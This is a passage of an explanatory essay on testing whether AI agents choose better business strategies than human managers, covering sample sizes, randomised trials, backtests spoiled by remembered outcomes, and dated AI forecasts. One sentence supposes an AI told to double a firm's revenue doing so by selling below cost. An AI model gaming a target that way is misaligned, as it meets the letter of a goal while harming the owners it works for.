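| 2 points | 3,500 | 700 |
| 5 points | 560 | 113 |
| 10 points | 140 | 28 |

A difference of two percentage points a year matters a lot to an owner, because money that grows by 10% a year instead of 8% is worth 20% more after a decade. But a study of 100 firms of each kind over five years would have only an 18% chance of detecting that difference. It would most likely find no significant difference, and both sides could cite that result in their favor.

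The calculation also assumes that every firm-year is independent. If a firm's results in different years have a correlation of 0.1, a five-year study needs 40% more data, or almost 5,000 firm-years in each group. Recessions that hit many firms at once raise the number further. Owners also choose whether to automate, so the two groups may differ in other ways that a larger sample would not correct.

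Simulations need far fewer runs. In Han and colleagues' simulation, the best agent's scores had a standard deviation of about $45 million. If people's scores varied as much, about 80 runs in each group would be enough to detect a difference of $20 million.

### Letting chance decide who decides

Firms can get an answer sooner by assigning decisions at random. Alibaba did this with customer service in August 2024, in an experiment covering 647 randomly selected workers and 680,676 chats, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). For 17 days, one group supervised an AI agent on the chats it could handle, while the others worked without it. The day after the experiment ended, Alibaba gave the agent to everyone. A strategy experiment would have to leave some managers without the agent for years, even if the early results looked good.

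For strategy, the most efficient design uses only the decisions on which the executive and the agent disagree. Whenever the executive wants to overrule the agent, a coin toss decides whose choice the firm follows. Suppose they disagree on one decision in five, and the executive's choices return 2 points more on average over all decisions. That gap comes entirely from the disagreements, so the executive's choices must return 10 points more on those. By the formula above, the firm needs about 280 disagreements, which would arise in about 1,400 decisions. Assigning every decision at random would require about 7,000 decisions.

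This design directly measures whether human overrides help, but it works worst for the most strategic decisions because those depend on each other. An executive who wins the toss on which product to sell but loses the one on price may end up with a combination that neither the executive nor the AI would have chosen. The design also doesn't shorten the wait for each result.

Assigning whole business units to agents or humans keeps each strategy intact. A retail chain could pair similar branches and give an agent control of one branch in each pair. If the paired branches' returns have a correlation of 0.8, comparing them cancels out most of the luck, and about 700 pair-years are enough to detect a 2-point difference. A large chain could manage that with 140 pairs over five years. But head office would still make the biggest commitments, such as entering a new country, so the test would cover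 local strategy better than those decisions.

An agent could also take turns with human managers in leading teams. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, repeatedly assigned leaders to random groups of people in a laboratory and measured how well each group solved problems. Leaders who improved their human teams also tended to do well with AI followers. Researchers could therefore do part of the comparison between agents and human managers cheaply with simulated staff, though solving problems in a laboratory is very different from carrying out a ten-year plan.

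The startup Skyfall AI plans a much simpler test, in which it would buy a company and give an AI the authority to double its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). IBTimes UK's *AI Is Coming for CEOs' Jobs Next* (2026) describes a $1 million bet on a small business. Revenue is easy to check, but an AI could double it by selling below cost. Even if the AI doubled revenue profitably, that would be only one observation, with no similar human-run company for comparison.

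### Replaying old decisions

Replaying past decisions avoids the wait for results. Researchers give an agent the information a company had in 2012, ask what the company should do next, and compare the answer with what happened. This test can mislead if the model's training data includes what happened.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even a faint memory of an outcome greatly improves a model's forecasting score. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give a 60% chance to something that did happen, for a Brier score of 0.16. If a partial memory moves it halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04, three quarters of the improvement it would get from knowing the answer outright. In the paper's model, the benefit is largest for outcomes that surprised people at the time and got a lot of coverage later. Many of the best-known decisions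 in business history fit that description.

Comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data end, the usual check for memorization, doesn't work. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of it on five leading models, using only events that happened too late for any of them to have memorized, and four still appeared to have memorized the outcomes. Models have more information about events close to the end of their training data, which produces the same pattern as memorization. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate memory from skill, however many questions researchers ask. Researchers also need a comparison, such as a similar model that has not seen the outcomes.

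Asking the model to forget what happened after the chosen day doesn't solve the problem either, as *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found in a test of nine models on 470 old forecasting questions. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably judge whether something they know dates from before or after that day. Search tools also leak later information, even when results are limited by date. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with Covid-19.

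Remembered outcomes can cause large errors in the results of simulated stock trading. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) tried to remove their effect, and the largest correction to any model's average return was −67.1%.

There are several partial remedies:

- Researchers can disguise the case. Han and colleagues called their lender "Company XYZ" and replaced the dates, though a good model may still recognize a pandemic from the economic figures.
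- They can test the model's memory first. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the model only a company and a date. If it confidently predicts the result from that, it is remembering, and the case should be dropped.
- They can train a model only on text from before the decision. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this from scratch for each cutoff date. One version's predictions of stock returns looked about a sixth stronger when its training included later text. But each model learned from only about 100 billion tokens, so its failure at strategy would say little about the best AI.

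Even a replay with no leaks shows only the results of what the company actually did. Replays therefore test forecasts better than decisions, unless researchers can find several similar companies that faced the same choice and chose differently. Researchers must also look for companies that later closed. Paleka and colleagues point out that such companies get less news coverage afterward, so questions written from the news tend to leave them out.

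### Results that would mislead

Humans could keep some strategic roles for reasons other than better judgment, such as laws that require directors to be human. Market shares are more informative where firms are free to choose between humans and AI agents, such as when deciding who sets a division's plan.

Slow adoption has a similar effect. Kahn (2026), in *For big companies seeking ROI from AI, people matter more than models*, reports futurist Amy Webb's view that large companies have to overcome risk aversion and "learned helplessness" before AI pays off. A company that avoids AI for those reasons will keep its human strategists even if an agent would do better. New firms have fewer habits to overcome, so they should show the effect of better AI strategy sooner.

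If customers prefer firms run by people, an automated firm could also lose market share despite choosing better strategies. That loss would support the weak version but not the strong one. Researchers could distinguish the two by studying markets such as wholesale parts, where buyers rarely know or care who set the strategy.

Human judgment also looks more important than it is when directors approve AI agents' plans without evaluating them. A high approval rate doesn't prove that this is happening, because the plans may be good. An auditor could test for it by slipping in a few plans with serious flaws. If directors approved those as readily as the rest, the agents would be making the decisions.

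Executives' relative pay can mislead as a test because it can rise even when the market values their work less. Suppose a chief executive earns ten times as much as an engineer. If AI halves engineers' pay and cuts executives' pay by 30%, the executive then earns 14 times as much. A test should also compare executives' pay with its past level and with the price of an AI that could do the job.

### Forecasts with dates

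The most aggressive of the recent forecasts that give dates comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

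Their main evidence is METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic on clearly defined tasks. METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on assumptions about how hard the tests are, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) agrees in *Updates from METR report* that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress after that.

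A superhuman AI researcher would be only partial evidence against a lasting human advantage in strategic judgment. Lifland and colleagues define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI, so people with AI tools might still do better. Such a system would have to choose its own research directions, which would undermine the case for human judgment in that task. But AI research gives much faster feedback than building factories, so the result might not extend to slower work.

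AI that beats top experts at "virtually all" tasks comes closer to refuting the strong version. Yet long-range strategy could be one of the exceptions, and nobody will have seen the results of the AI's ten-year plans by the end of 2027. If no such AI has appeared by then, that won't refute the opposite view either, since the forecasters gave it roughly even odds of appearing. Their earlier scenario was also too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of that scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

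A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May 2026 gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives artificial general intelligence an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2050. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047. The panel's definition requires an AI that is on sale, costs at most five times as much as a person, and outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks.

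An AI could meet this definition without refuting either version of the claim. The 10% of tasks it is allowed to fail might include an executive's few large commitments, and it might not be worth hiring if it costs five times as much as a person. The test also depends on expert opinion, because a majority of the panel has to agree that the AI qualifies.

The panel's forecasts about verifiable tasks will be easier to check, and some already look too cautious. In the spring, the median expert thought that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. The same experts expected AI to reach eight hours around 2030. METR now reports a working week at 50% success. That implies between 7 and 13 hours at 80%, depending on which of the curves described earlier is right, so AI may already have reached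 the eight-hour mark. This is a reason to doubt the pace of progress the panel forecast for programming, but not necessarily for strategy.

None of these forecasts is directly about whether agents choose better strategies than people. A more direct question might be whether, by the end of 2029, an AI agent working alone will outscore the median of 50 experienced managers with AI tools in a simulated company whose rules are new to the agent and the managers. Both sides could put a probability on that now and later check the result from the scores, without relying on a panel's opinion.
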